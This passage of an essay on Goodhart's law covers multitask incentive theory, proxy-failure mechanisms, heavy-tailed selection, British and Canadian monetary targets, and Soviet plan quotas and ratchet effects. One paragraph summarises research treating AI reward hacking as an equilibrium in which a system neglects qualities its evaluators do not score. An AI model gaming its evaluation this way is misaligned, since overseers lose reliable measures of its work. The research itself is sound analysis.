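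If the tasks compete fully, the best bonus can be zero. Suppose the teacher cares only about the total number of hours, not how they are divided. On a fixed wage, the teacher is willing to divide them as the school asks. With even a small bonus, the teacher earns more for every hour moved to examined skills, so the teacher moves them all and the value drops to nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a similar result for a building contractor, which holds even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. They used it to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to record. Commercial building contracts often do, and they suggested that this is because commercial buyers are better able to specify and check the quality of the work.

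### When a strong bonus works

The conclusion reverses if doing one task makes the other easier, as preparing a class for an examination might make it easier to teach the rest of the subject. If each extra unit of examined effort led the teacher to add 0.2 units of unexamined effort, a bonus that raised examined effort to 10 would raise unexamined effort to 6, and the value would be 60. It is not enough for the result to depend on both tasks. In the original example each task is worthless without the other, and the bonus still does harm.

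A strong bonus can also improve results when staff were neglecting the measured task. If the teacher had started with 1 unit of examined effort and 5 of unexamined effort, the same changes, a gain of 5 in the first and a loss of 3 in the second, would have raised the value from 5 to 12. Whether a target helps therefore depends on how people divided their time before it was set, which no one can tell from the target figure alone.

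Employers can also change the job instead of the pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that, when tasks can be separated freely, it is best to give the easily measured ones to one worker with a strong bonus and the rest to another with weaker incentives. Employers can also forbid competing activities, and Holmstrom and Milgrom interpreted some rigid bureaucratic rules as a reasonable response to poor measurement. They acknowledged that tasks often can't be separated, because the same worker controls both the speed of the work and the care taken over it.

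Their supporting evidence was suggestive. In American fast-food chains, franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. In the model, a strong reward for current sales is safer for franchisees because they own the restaurant and bear the loss if they let it run down. But the two groups may differ in other ways, and randomised trials of performance pay test the model more directly.

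Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied the same reasoning to AI systems. In their model, a system divides a fixed amount of effort among many qualities, only some of which its evaluators score. They proved that the system puts less effort into unscored qualities than it would in the ideal allocation. It can also neglect a scored quality if that quality's weight in the score is too low. They also pointed out that adding tools greatly increases the number of combinations to check. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so evaluation falls behind unless the resources for it grow nearly as fast. Wang and Huang regard the distortion as inevitable, but they assume that effort on one quality never helps another, which rules out the main case in which a strong bonus works. They also compare the system with an ideal allocation, and a system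 could fall short of that ideal and still be much better than one that nobody had evaluated.

### Four mechanisms

Output distortion is only one way a proxy can fail. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish extremal, causal, adversarial and regressional mechanisms. All but the adversarial mechanism can also occur in engineered systems.

In the extremal case, a relation that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. Suppose a hospital group finds that wards with 85 per cent of their beds full treat more patients per nurse than wards with 70 per cent full, and sets a target of 100 per cent. A ward that meets the target has no free bed for the next emergency. The original finding was correct for the wards in the sample, and the managers did not cheat. An engineer makes the same mistake by measuring how wind speed varies with height near the ground and assuming that the pattern continues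 above the atmospheric boundary layer, where the pattern is different.

Causal failures happen when the controller's action changes the link between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher whose pupils take two tests, with marks that correlate partly because some pupils have better test technique than others. If the teacher trains them all in technique, marks may rise on both tests, but differences in technique no longer contribute to the correlation, so one mark becomes a worse guide to the other. The pupils need not be any worse off. Similarly, putting a lamp beside a heating system's thermometer raises the reading without warming the house.

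Adversarial failures involve someone other than the person using the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding the snakes. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a better-documented case from 1989, when a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving geography pupils the answers to a statewide test of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. The failure would be causal if a school altered its pupils' marks and then relied on them itself, but it is adversarial when the person being judged alters the results. The term is a little harsh for the honest, hard-working teacher in the multitask model, but that case is adversarial too, because the teacher responds to the bonus and not to the school's goal.

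The regressional mechanism is the simplest, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure. In this model, the proxy is the goal plus random noise. For example, an education authority ranks schools by one year's results, which depend on the quality of the teaching and on luck with that year's pupils. If quality and luck are independent and each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected share of a school's lead over the average that comes from quality is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the results, or 100/(100 + 100) = 1/2. So a school 20 points above average is probably about 10 points better than average, and its results are likely to fall by about 10 points the next year even if nothing in the school has changed. Similarly, an engineer who picks the best of a batch of motors on an unreliable test rig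 can expect it to perform worse than it did in the test.

This hardly counts as Goodhart's law, because half of a lead is real both before and after the authority begins choosing schools by their results. The highest-scoring school is still the best choice, and choosing more strictly still finds better schools, though they are not as good as their scores suggest.

### When harder selection stops helping

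That reassuring result depends on the shape of the noise's distribution. With normal distributions, a very high score usually combines moderately large amounts of quality and luck, because an extreme amount of either is so rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a mathematical essay on the problem, contrasts this with "heavy-tailed" distributions, in which extreme values are much more common. If quality and luck have the same heavy-tailed distribution, quality still accounts for half of a very high score on average, but a typical top score is due almost entirely to quality or almost entirely to luck, with equal probability. If luck has the heavier tail, nearly all of the very highest scores are due to luck.

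El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed how stricter selection by a proxy affects the goal. In a simple numerical example of one of their set-ups, the true quality of job applicants is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. Each applicant's score is their quality plus an independent error, and a firm hires everyone whose score reaches a cut-off. The table gives the average quality of those hired for three kinds of error.

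| Cut-off | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1. For the exponential errors, the chance of one above *x* falls by a factor of eight each time *x* increases by 1. The power-law errors are at least 1, and the chance of one above *x* is 1/*x*³.

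At a cut-off of 2 the three kinds of error give nearly the same result, so the firm could not tell from its early experience which kind it had. The results diverge at stricter cut-offs because the advantage of higher quality changes differently with each kind of error. An applicant of quality 1 needs an error smaller by 1 than an applicant of quality 0. With power-law errors and a cut-off of 2, the best applicant needs an error of at least 1 and the worst needs an error of at least 2, which is one-eighth as likely. At a cut-off of 11 they need errors of at least 10 and 11, and the chances are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,331. Quality now makes little difference, and the firm is hiring almost at random. With exponential errors the best applicant is eight times as likely as the worst to pass at any of these cut-offs, so a stricter cut-off gains nothing. With normal errors the best applicant is 7 times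 as likely as the worst to pass at a cut-off of 2 and about 110 times as likely at a cut-off of 5.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation of the proxy is useless, as with the exponential errors, and strong when it is harmful, as with the power-law errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the analysis to errors that are not independent of the goal and added a benign form. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, summarise both papers' results as a comparison of tails. If the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy between proxy and goal, optimising the proxy remains useful, which is the benign case. As the discrepancy's tail becomes heavier than the goal's, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. The proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

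El-Mhamdi and Hoang define the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law by the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers, which can be misleading. With normal distributions, that correlation also falls towards zero, although very slowly, while the average quality of those selected keeps rising. Someone who checked only the correlation might abandon a measure that was still useful.

With independent errors, the average quality of the people hired can fall back towards 0.5, the result of choosing at random, but never below it, because a better applicant always needs a smaller error to reach the same score. Selection can be harmful, in the sense of doing worse than random choice, only if the errors depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which worse options have heavier-tailed errors, and the average value of the goal falls without limit as selection becomes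 stricter. Investment funds could come close to this if honest managers report roughly what they earned and fraudulent ones can report anything, since an investor who always picked the highest reported return would end up with a fraudulent fund.

Making a measure more accurate for only some people can even worsen the results of selecting by it. In an example from the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, quality is normally distributed, and the measure is exact for anyone more than one standard deviation from the average but has large normal errors for everyone else. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre people with lucky errors. However high the cut-off, the average quality of those chosen stays within one standard deviation of the overall average. If the measure had been equally inaccurate for everybody, the average quality of those chosen would have kept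 rising with the cut-off.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for how strictly to select on a proxy when its errors are heavy-tailed. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, selection should be no stricter than the top 49 per cent, and even at 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent. Most competitive examinations would break this rule, but it comes from cases in which the goal is bounded and the errors are not. When they gave the goal a power-law distribution as well, in one example, selection became harmful only at about the top one in four million.

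Maier and colleagues argue that the people running a system cannot know in advance which form applies, because they cannot measure the discrepancy without writing down the goal, which they cannot do. They treat the strong form as a plausible default for general-purpose AI and conclude that developers should limit how hard they optimise. Not knowing how heavy the tail is justifies caution, but it is not evidence that the tail is heavy. An organisation can learn something about its own discrepancy by examining a sample of cases closely, for instance by inspecting the schools with the best results. Researchers experimenting with machine-learning systems can learn more, because they can set the goal themselves.

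### What the models leave out about people

The models of selection treat the discrepancy as a fixed property of the measure, and Majka and El-Mhamdi state that theirs contains no adversarial player. In an organisation, the discrepancy changes when people learn what the measure is for. In the education authority example, quality and luck each had a standard deviation of 10 points. If the authority starts closing schools with poor results, the weakest schools have the most to fear and may inflate their results the most. If the errors' standard deviation then rises to 20 points and their correlation with quality becomes −0.5, the covariance between error and quality is −100. This cancels the variance of quality, so the results carry no information about which schools are better, and an analyst could not have predicted this from the old errors.

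Falsification can also give the errors a heavier tail, because a manager who invents a patient count can be wrong by any amount, while a clerk's miscount is usually off by only a few. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results therefore give an organisation a reason to be most suspicious of its best figures, particularly if the people reporting them stand to gain.

The agent in the multitask model responds to the measure, but in a rather simple way. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the agent may manipulate the measure, so the principal must set the bonus by weighing the extra work it produces against the effort wasted on manipulation. To do this, the principal has to know how hard manipulation is for the agent, but staff usually discover new ways to manipulate a measure before their managers do. The agent also plans for a single period under a settled pay scheme, so has no reason to hold back this year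 for fear of a higher target next year. The model also leaves out Kydland and Prescott's problem, that the controller may change the rules after people have acted.

The model's most important assumption about people may be that a teacher's willingness to give unmeasured effort for nothing is constant. The fixed wage does well because the teacher gives 5 units of this effort. In reality, a bonus might reduce that willingness by suggesting to teachers that only examined work counts, or colleagues and professional pride might sustain it despite the bonus. If a bonus reduced willingness enough to lower unexamined effort from 2 to 1, the value in the original example would fall from 20 to 10. If pride kept unexamined effort at 4, the value would rise to 40, and the bonus would be a success.

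## Monetary targets in the 1970s and 1980s

The bank customers whose behaviour prompted Goodhart's remark moved their money to wherever it earned most, and in doing so disrupted a statistical relation that the Bank of England had hoped to use to steer the economy. Unlike teachers on a bonus, who know which figure their pay depends on, most of these customers had no target figure in mind. Goodhart, who advised the Bank on monetary policy, had helped to estimate the relation, and he later helped to design one of the controls introduced after it failed.

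### Why money looked like a lever

Governments set targets for money growth as a proxy for their goal, low inflation. National income in cash terms equals the quantity of money multiplied by its velocity, the average number of times a year that each pound is spent on output. This is true by definition, but it helps a government control inflation only if velocity is predictable. If velocity rises by 1 per cent a year, a government that holds money growth to 7 per cent can expect cash income to grow by about 8 per cent. If real output grows by 3 per cent, prices will then rise by about 5 per cent.

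To control the proxy, the Bank needed to know how much money people would want to hold at given incomes, prices and interest rates. Goodhart and Crockett (1970), in *The importance of money*, reviewed earlier estimates and added their own. Price (1972), in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, studied the delays in people's responses and concluded that such equations explained the past well enough to guide policy. A Bank paper with the same main title, Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), used an equation of the form

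ln *M*\* = *a* + *b* ln *Y* + ln *P* − *c* ln(1 + *r*),

where *M*\* is the money people want to hold, *Y* is real income, *P* is the price level and *r* is the interest rate on competing assets such as government bonds. People close a fixed share of the gap between actual and desired holdings each quarter.

Hacche first estimated the equation on data from 1963 to the third quarter of 1971. For M3, a broad measure covering cash and nearly all bank deposits, a 1 per cent rise in real income eventually raised holdings by 0.45 per cent, and people made about 83 per cent of the adjustment within a year. Higher bond yields reduced holdings, so the Bank could raise interest rates to slow money growth, because people would move from deposits into bonds. But the relation was less secure than Price's conclusion suggested, because the estimated effect of income on M3 was not statistically distinguishable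 from zero.

### The 1971 reform

Until September 1971, the big British banks had a cartel that fixed the interest on ordinary deposit accounts at 2 percentage points below the Bank of England's official rate. The Bank also set ceilings on their lending. A reform called Competition and Credit Control abolished both the cartel and the ceilings. The Bank then meant to restrain credit mainly through interest rates, but ministers were unwilling to let them rise far enough.

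The banks began to compete for large deposits at market rates. Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first quarter of 1974, M3 grew by about 75 per cent and companies' holdings of it doubled. M1, which consisted of cash and current accounts, grew by only 20 per cent. Hacche's M3 equation predicted too little growth in nine of the next ten quarters, and in eight of them the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. The M1 equation had errors that large in only two quarters.

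Some of the growth in M3 came from "round-tripping", in which companies borrowed from banks and deposited the money again. When deposit rates rose above the rate banks charged their best customers, a company could borrow £1 million at 10 per cent, deposit it at 10.5 per cent and make £5,000 a year. This added £1 million to M3 without anyone spending more.

The oil price rise of late 1973 can't explain the M3 errors. They were already large in the last quarter of 1971, and Hacche's forecasts used actual incomes, prices and interest rates, so they already allowed for any effect of oil through those channels. Deregulation is a much better explanation, because the equations failed worst for the kinds of money that banks had begun to compete for. Canada had abolished its own banking cartel in 1967, and Hacche noted that Canadian money figures behaved similarly over the next two years, long before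 the country had a monetary target.

The Bank could not have predicted from the old data how depositors would react to competing rates. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, recalls that the cartel had fixed the differences between rates for decades, so nobody had experience of what happened when those differences changed. In 1969 he and two colleagues had separately written papers on what might replace the ceilings, and a common theme was that the Bank would need some power to stop banks bidding for deposits.

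### The corset

The Bank of England introduced the "corset" in December 1973. A bank whose interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a set rate had to place money with the Bank of England at no interest. The required sum rose in steps from 5 to 50 per cent of the excess. The Bank applied the scheme in three periods before abolishing it in June 1980.

Banks got round the corset by guaranteeing companies' IOUs, known as bills, for investors to buy directly, rather than taking deposits and lending them on. The company got its loan and the investor got an asset about as safe as a deposit, but the bill fell outside both the corset and the money figures. *The supplementary special deposits scheme* (1982), the Bank's review of the corset, estimates that bills held outside the banks rose from £150 million in early 1978 to nearly £2,700 million by mid-1980. After the corset was abolished, they fell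 below £500 million.

While the corset was off in 1977 and 1978, banks also prepared for its return by expanding the deposits it would restrict, to start from a higher base. Those deposits grew by 21 per cent, while sterling M3, the part of M3 held in pounds, grew by 14 per cent. The Bank responded by backdating the base for the corset's third period.

The bills are the clearest evidence of gaming in the British episode, because they multiplied under the control and mostly disappeared when it ended. But the amounts were modest. Sterling M3 was then roughly £60 billion, so the return of those bills to the banks could have added about 4 per cent to it. Unrecorded deposits returning from abroad would have added more.

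### Sterling M3 under Thatcher

The Labour government announced Britain's first published money targets in 1976, during a sterling crisis and under pressure from financial markets and the International Monetary Fund. Hotson (2010), who worked at the Bank of England in those years, writes in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* that the targets were not based on a stable equation. In 1977 two of the Bank's economists had reported internally that they could find no simple equation for M3. The Bank chose a broad measure of money partly because government borrowing affects it, so a target would put pressure on ministers to borrow less. One Bank director hoped for "a tighter rope round the Chancellor's neck", according to the archival history *The long road to 1981*.

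Margaret Thatcher's government, elected in 1979, made sterling M3 the centre of its plan to reduce inflation. In March 1980 it published declining targets for several years ahead. The table shows the target and recorded growth of sterling M3 in three periods, and the annual rise in retail prices at the end of each. *The long road to 1981* gives the money figures for the first two periods, and the Bank's *Operation of monetary policy* gives those for the third.

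| Period | Target growth (%) | Recorded growth (%) | Inflation at end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1979 to April 1980 | 7–11 | 9.6 | 21.8 |
| February 1980 to April 1981 | 7–11 | 19.1 | 12.0 |
| Year to December 1986 | 11–15 | 18.2 | 3.7 |

Inflation was highest when the government met its target, though a large rise in value added tax in 1979 had contributed to that inflation. Monetarists expected money to affect prices only after a long delay, but inflation was below 5 per cent for most of 1983, two years after the huge overshoot. In 1980 the official interest rate had reached 17 per cent, the pound was strong, M1 was growing slowly and the economy was in a deep recession. These were all signs that policy was tight, and only broad money suggested that it was loose. The government cut interest rates in July and November 1980, while sterling M3 was far above its target range.

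In an October 1986 lecture, *Financial change and broad money*, the Governor of the Bank of England admitted that the government had met only two of its last six annual targets. One of the two was the 1982–83 target, which ministers had raised from 5–9 to 8–12 per cent. He attributed the failures mainly to deregulation. The government had ended exchange controls in 1979 and the corset in 1980, and banks had moved into mortgages and competed harder for deposits. The share of the big London banks' deposits held in current accounts or ordinary seven-day accounts fell from 71 per cent in 1980 to 41 per cent in 1985. Holding money had become more attractive, so velocity, which had risen for most of the post-war period, fell by about 4 per cent a year. At that rate, money growth of 12 per cent corresponds to cash income growth of only 7.5 per cent.

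In *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, the economist Mark Taylor later found an equation for sterling M3 that showed no break after the 1971 reform and forecast well from 1981 to 1985. Its main new feature was the interest rate on new high-interest cheque accounts. This supports the deregulation explanation, but the equation would not have made the targets work, because a government setting a target for four years ahead in 1980 could not have included the interest on accounts that did not yet exist.

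Ministers gave up the target for broad money in stages. In October 1985, as Hansard records, they declined to tighten policy to bring sterling M3 back into range, because other indicators did not justify it. In the March 1987 Budget, according to Hansard (1987), the Chancellor kept a target of 2 to 6 per cent for M0, a very narrow measure made up mostly of cash, and accepted the Governor's argument against setting one for broad money.

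Inflation had fallen from over 20 per cent to about 3 per cent by the time of the Governor's lecture. The targets may have helped by committing the government to high interest rates and lower borrowing. But inflation also fell in other large economies, and lower prices for oil and other commodities contributed near the end.

### Canada

The Bank of Canada adopted a target for M1 in 1975. It began with a range of 10 to 15 per cent a year and lowered it in steps to 4 to 8 per cent by 1981. It generally kept M1 within or below the range, but inflation was still over 12 per cent in 1981. Canadian banks had introduced accounts that paid daily interest, and high interest rates gave customers a strong reason to use them. Customers moved money out of M1 and into these accounts, so slow growth in M1 no longer meant slow growth in spending. The Bank of Canada dropped the target in 1982.

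Canada therefore met its target while inflation stayed high, and Britain missed its target while inflation fell. In both countries, the targeted measure of money became a poor guide to inflation because customers moved money into accounts that paid better interest. In Canada the target itself probably contributed, since the central bank restrained M1 by raising interest rates, which gave customers more reason to take money out of accounts that paid no interest.

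### Did the chosen targets fail worst?

Goodhart later discussed the remark in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, now in the second edition of the *Elgar Encyclopedia of Central Banking* (2025). In the text reposted in 2018, he recalls that each country tended to choose as its target the measure of money that had previously had the most stable relation with cash income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. He accepts that the oil shock, the property crash and volatile interest rates of 1973 and 1974 would have done some damage, but finds it remarkable that the breakdowns "seemed most extreme" in the chosen targets. He also repeats a remark attributed to Gerald Bouey, then Governor of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

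The failure of monetary relations by 1975 is hard to accept as evidence about targets, because targets only a few months old could hardly have caused it. By Hotson's chronology, West Germany published the first target in late 1974, the United States, Switzerland and Canada followed in 1975, and Britain followed in 1976. Some central banks had unpublished objectives earlier, but *The long road to 1981* finds that the British authorities cared little about monetary control before 1975. Britain also did not target its most stable measure of money. The Bank of England's research still found a reasonably stable relation for M1 in 1978, but the government kept its target for broad money.

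Where a central bank chose the measure with the best record, that record was probably due in part to luck, so the measure was likely to perform somewhat worse afterwards even if nobody reacted to the target. To separate this effect from the effect of control, economists would need to compare targeted and untargeted measures in many countries, before and after each target. But only a handful of countries had targets, and most were changing their banking rules at the same time.

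West Germany is the hardest case to reconcile with a strong version of Goodhart's law. It had targeted money for longest, yet in 1986 the Governor of the Bank of England described its relation between money and income as "enviably predictable", though perhaps beginning to shift. He suggested that long-established universal banks, which offer every kind of financial service, had protected Germany and Switzerland from the upheavals in Britain and America. If he was right, a target can coexist with a stable relation for years, as long as banks and their customers have little reason to change their habits.

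### Targeting inflation itself

New Zealand adopted an inflation target in 1990, Canada in 1991, and Britain in October 1992, a month after leaving Europe's system of linked exchange rates. Britain's target was a range of 1 to 4 per cent. CERF's *Goodhart's Law and Monetary Policy*, a post by an American forecasting centre, recommends aiming directly at the objective to get round Goodhart's law.

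An inflation target does not depend on velocity. If people start to hold more money, the central bank can revise its forecast and keep the same target. Inflation is also harder to disguise than money growth. A bank can turn a deposit into a bill at little cost, but when a shop raises its prices, statisticians can record the increase. Public anticipation can even help, since firms and workers who expect 2 per cent inflation set prices and wages accordingly.

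In the decade after the Bank of England gained control of interest rates in 1997, British inflation stayed close to target and the country had no recession. But *The U.K.'s Rocky Road to Stability* (Batini and Nelson, 2005) looks for the origins of this stability in half a century of policy changes, not just those of 1992 and 1997. In 2003 the economists Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared seven rich countries that had adopted inflation targets with thirteen that had not. Inflation fell more in the seven, but it had started higher there. Once Ball and Sheridan allowed for this, they found no clear benefit from the targets.

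Meeting the inflation target also did not prevent the financial crisis. Consumer prices were steady for years before 2007 while banks took on dangerous amounts of debt, which the consumer price index does not measure. Low inflation was close to what central banks wanted, but it was not their only aim.

Inflation then rose far above target as economies reopened after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices. In 2022 it peaked at 11.1 per cent in Britain, 8.1 per cent in Canada and 7.3 per cent in New Zealand. The central banks had misjudged the disturbance and acted late. This failure differed from that of sterling M3 because the consumer price index still measured the rise in living costs that central banks were supposed to prevent. Ben Bernanke's 2024 review of the Bank of England's forecasting found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but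 that other forecasters had done about as badly.

Governments can directly change even a consumer price index. In October 2022 the British government capped household energy prices, which lowered measured inflation and shifted much of the cost to taxpayers. This was hardly gaming, since the cap gave households real relief, but it shows that the index and the full cost to the public can diverge.

Expectations of inflation several years ahead stayed broadly in line with the British target, and inflation was back at 2 per cent in May 2024, although it rose again to 3.8 per cent in summer 2025. Defenders of inflation targets can argue that high inflation lasted much longer in the 1970s, when there was no such target. But the oil shocks, the trade unions and the exchange-rate system were different then, and by 2021 almost every rich country had an inflation target or something close to one, so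 there was no group of similar countries without targets to compare them with.

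## Output targets in planned economies

From the end of the 1920s until the late 1980s, the Soviet government used output targets to run nearly all of the country's industry and most of its farming. Unlike the bank customers who upset Britain's monetary targets, Soviet managers had targets of their own to meet, and much of their pay depended on them.

### Plan, report, bonus, next plan

*Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), a study of false accounting by Soviet managers, describes how a plan reached the factory. The Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, set the priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories, farms and offices. Managers reported their output, and their pay and prospects depended on the ratio of reported to planned output. Planners then used these reports to set the next plan.

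In the thermostat comparison, the planners were the controller and the manager's report was the sensor. Unlike a thermostat, the planners raised the target once it had been reached. According to Linz's encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect*, they estimated a factory's capacity from its past output and added an allowance for higher productivity, without a matching increase in materials. They called this "planning from the achieved level".

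Soviet planning had a safeguard that hospital waiting-time reporting lacks. Most factories supplied other factories, and a buyer who needed steel to meet its own quota would notice at once if the steel did not come. The buyer could therefore act as a check on the supplier's reports, like the telltales on Wiener's railway signals. But goods were scarce and buyers depended on their suppliers' goodwill, so they often kept quiet about missing deliveries.

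### Tonnes, roubles and tonne-kilometres

Planners in Moscow could not know how many nails of each size every builder needed, so they set quotas for total output. A quota in tonnes rewarded weight and penalised factories that saved material. In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because planners counted their output in tonnes. A quota in roubles rewarded the use of expensive materials. Transport depots had quotas in tonne-kilometres, the weight of a load multiplied by the distance it travels. A depot that sent 10 tonnes of bricks 200 kilometres instead of 100 doubled its measured output without delivering any more bricks. These are all examples of output distortion. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, producers neglected the work that was not measured, which here was making what customers could use.

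The most famous example is a factory that met its quota in tonnes by making a single gigantic nail. It comes from a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, which contributors to Skeptics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, date to 1954. They also found a 1957 Newsweek report about a supposedly real factory on the Volga that made only small nails when its quota was set by number, and only large ones once it was set by weight. Newsweek may have been retelling a joke, and *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, an article on British health care, treats the nail factory as probably apocryphal. A better-supported example, which one contributor cites from a book on Soviet planning, is a factory that avoided switching to superior models of chemical equipment because they were lighter.

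Satire of this kind had official approval. Time magazine described another *Krokodil* cover showing a man at a water pump filling milk cans labelled "100% fulfilled". The head of the country's meat and milk production promptly lost his job. So Soviet leaders knew about the distortions, but they could only set quotas from Moscow as totals in some unit.

Planners valued output at fixed prices, so a factory could not meet a rouble quota by openly charging more. *Plans, Prices, and Corruption* (Harrison and Kim, 2006) explains how factories got round this. A new or improved product had no earlier price, so planners based one on the costs that the factory reported. The factory could exaggerate those costs and then make more of the new product and less of the old. For example, if a lathe had a fixed price of 1,000 roubles and a slightly altered model was priced at 1,200, a factory that switched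 from making 100 old lathes to 100 new ones would report 20 per cent more output.

The American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried to remove this hidden inflation from the official figures. The table compares the official growth rates for 1951 to 1987 with the CIA's, in per cent a year.

| Branch | Official figure | CIA estimate | Hidden inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 11.2 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
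| Chemicals | 10.6 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Light industry | 5.4 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Electric power | 8.9 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| Fuels | 5.6 | 5.5 | 0.1 |

Over 36 years, the official growth rate for machinery amounts to a 46-fold rise in output, and the CIA's rate to a sevenfold rise. For fuels, the two rates nearly agree. Coal changes little from year to year, while a factory can redesign a machine every year. Although the CIA's figures are themselves estimates, the pattern across branches of industry suggests that measured output stays closer to actual output when the product is uniform.

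### The threshold and the ratchet

Joseph Berliner, an American economist who questioned Soviet émigrés, found that a director whose factory fell 1 per cent short of its monthly plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary, and in some cases far more. When all that counts is whether a cut-off is met, results cluster just inside it, a pattern known as the threshold effect.

A tank factory in Chelyabinsk, one of the cases in Harrison's study, falsely reported that it had met its monthly plan two months in a row. On 31 August 1943 it reported that month's plan fulfilled, but it did not finish the work until 15 September. At the end of September it still had 44 per cent of that month's plan to complete, and the provincial party secretary told the director to make up the shortfall by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported 100.3 per cent, and four days later the minister congratulated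 the director on third prize in a national competition. The factory did not reach the quota until 15 October. The workers knew that it had not earned the prize, and their grumbling probably exposed the fraud.

In 16 cases for which Harrison has the false figure that managers reported, the lowest was 100 per cent of the plan and the median was 100.9. These managers could have claimed much more, and exceeding the plan earned a further bonus, but a higher figure would have meant a higher plan the next year. Fear of a higher plan also discouraged honest managers from producing more. The ratchet effect is this practice of holding back performance now because the next period's target will depend on it.

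Suppose a factory can make 120 units in each of two years. This year's plan is 100, and next year's plan will equal this year's output. The manager gets a bonus of 40 per cent of a month's salary for meeting the plan, plus 1 per cent for each unit above it.

| Output this year | Bonus this year | Plan next year | Output next year | Bonus next year | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 100 | 120 | 60 | 100 |
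| 110 | 50 | 110 | 120 | 50 | 100 |
| 120 | 60 | 120 | 120 | 40 | 100 |

Each extra unit this year earns 1 per cent now and costs 1 per cent next year, so the total bonus over the two years is the same either way. If the extra 20 units are any trouble to make, the manager will stop at 100. Uncertainty strengthens the case for stopping. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that late supplies will cut next year's capacity to 110. A manager who makes 120 this year then risks losing next year's entire bonus, and can expect 90 per cent of a month's salary over the two years, compared with 97.5 per cent for one who stops at 100.

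Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called this way of setting targets an almost universal feature of economic planning, and modelled it over many periods. A simple calculation of the same kind shows how much it weakens a bonus. Let each unit above the target earn *b* and each unit below it cost *b*. Each year planners move the target by a fraction *λ* of the gap between output and target, and the manager discounts future money at an interest rate *r*. An extra unit now earns *b*, but it raises next year's target by *λ*, the following year's by *λ*(1 − *λ*), and so on. The lost bonuses have a present value of *bλ*/(*λ* + *r*), so the manager's real reward for the unit is

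*b* − *bλ*/(*λ* + *r*) = *br*/(*λ* + *r*).

With an interest rate of 10 per cent and a target that moves the whole way each year, the reward is one-eleventh of *b*. If the target moves a fifth of the way, the reward is a third of *b*. In this version, the ratchet weakens the incentive but does not reverse it.

Keren, Miller and Thornton (1983), in *The Ratchet*, analysed the standard Soviet bonus scheme and found that the ratchet typically, but not always, led managers to produce below capacity. In the two-year example, a little impatience is enough to change the manager's choice. If the manager values next year's bonus at 90 per cent of this year's, making 120 units now is worth 60 + 36 = 96, while stopping at 100 is worth 40 + 54 = 94. Bain, Miller and colleagues (1987), in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, also found that managers understate their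 capacity only under certain conditions, and that planners could use the ratchet to learn how fast average capacity was growing.

Moving managers regularly between jobs also weakens the ratchet, since a manager who expects to be elsewhere next year has no reason to fear next year's plan. *Job transfers and incentives in complex organizations* uses this to explain why Soviet enterprises and the American armed forces routinely transferred people, even though transfers seem to waste their knowledge of their jobs. But a manager who will soon leave also has less to fear from filing a false report, and Harrison found that some fraudulent managers were counting on this.

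No one knows how much output the Soviet Union lost to the ratchet, because factories that successfully hid their capacity left no record of it. Factories sometimes held back without leaving machines idle. According to Linz, managers saved materials for the following year, traded them with other factories for cash or favours, or made extra goods and left them out of the report. During the reforms of the late 1980s, the government lengthened the plan period to five years to remove the ratchet, but it persisted because bonuses still depended mainly on annual targets.

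The political scientist Christopher Hood later drew on this research into planned economies and found threshold effects, ratchet effects and output distortion in British public services. *Improving the Understanding and Use of Performance Indicators in Public Sector Management*, a summary written for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, describes his work.

### False reports in the archives

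Émigrés told Western interviewers that managers often falsified their reports, but only by small amounts, because big lies were dangerous. Harrison compared this account with two sets of once-secret Soviet records. The first came from a crackdown on *pripiski*, the fictional goods that managers added to their reports. In July 1946 a secret decree ordered prosecutors to pursue these cases, and courts held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947. They convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted by the end of January 1947. Most offenders went to prison, and four received death sentences.

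The second set came from the Communist Party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. Its files contain 101 cases of plan fraud from 1943 to 1962, and investigators considered 88 of them substantiated.

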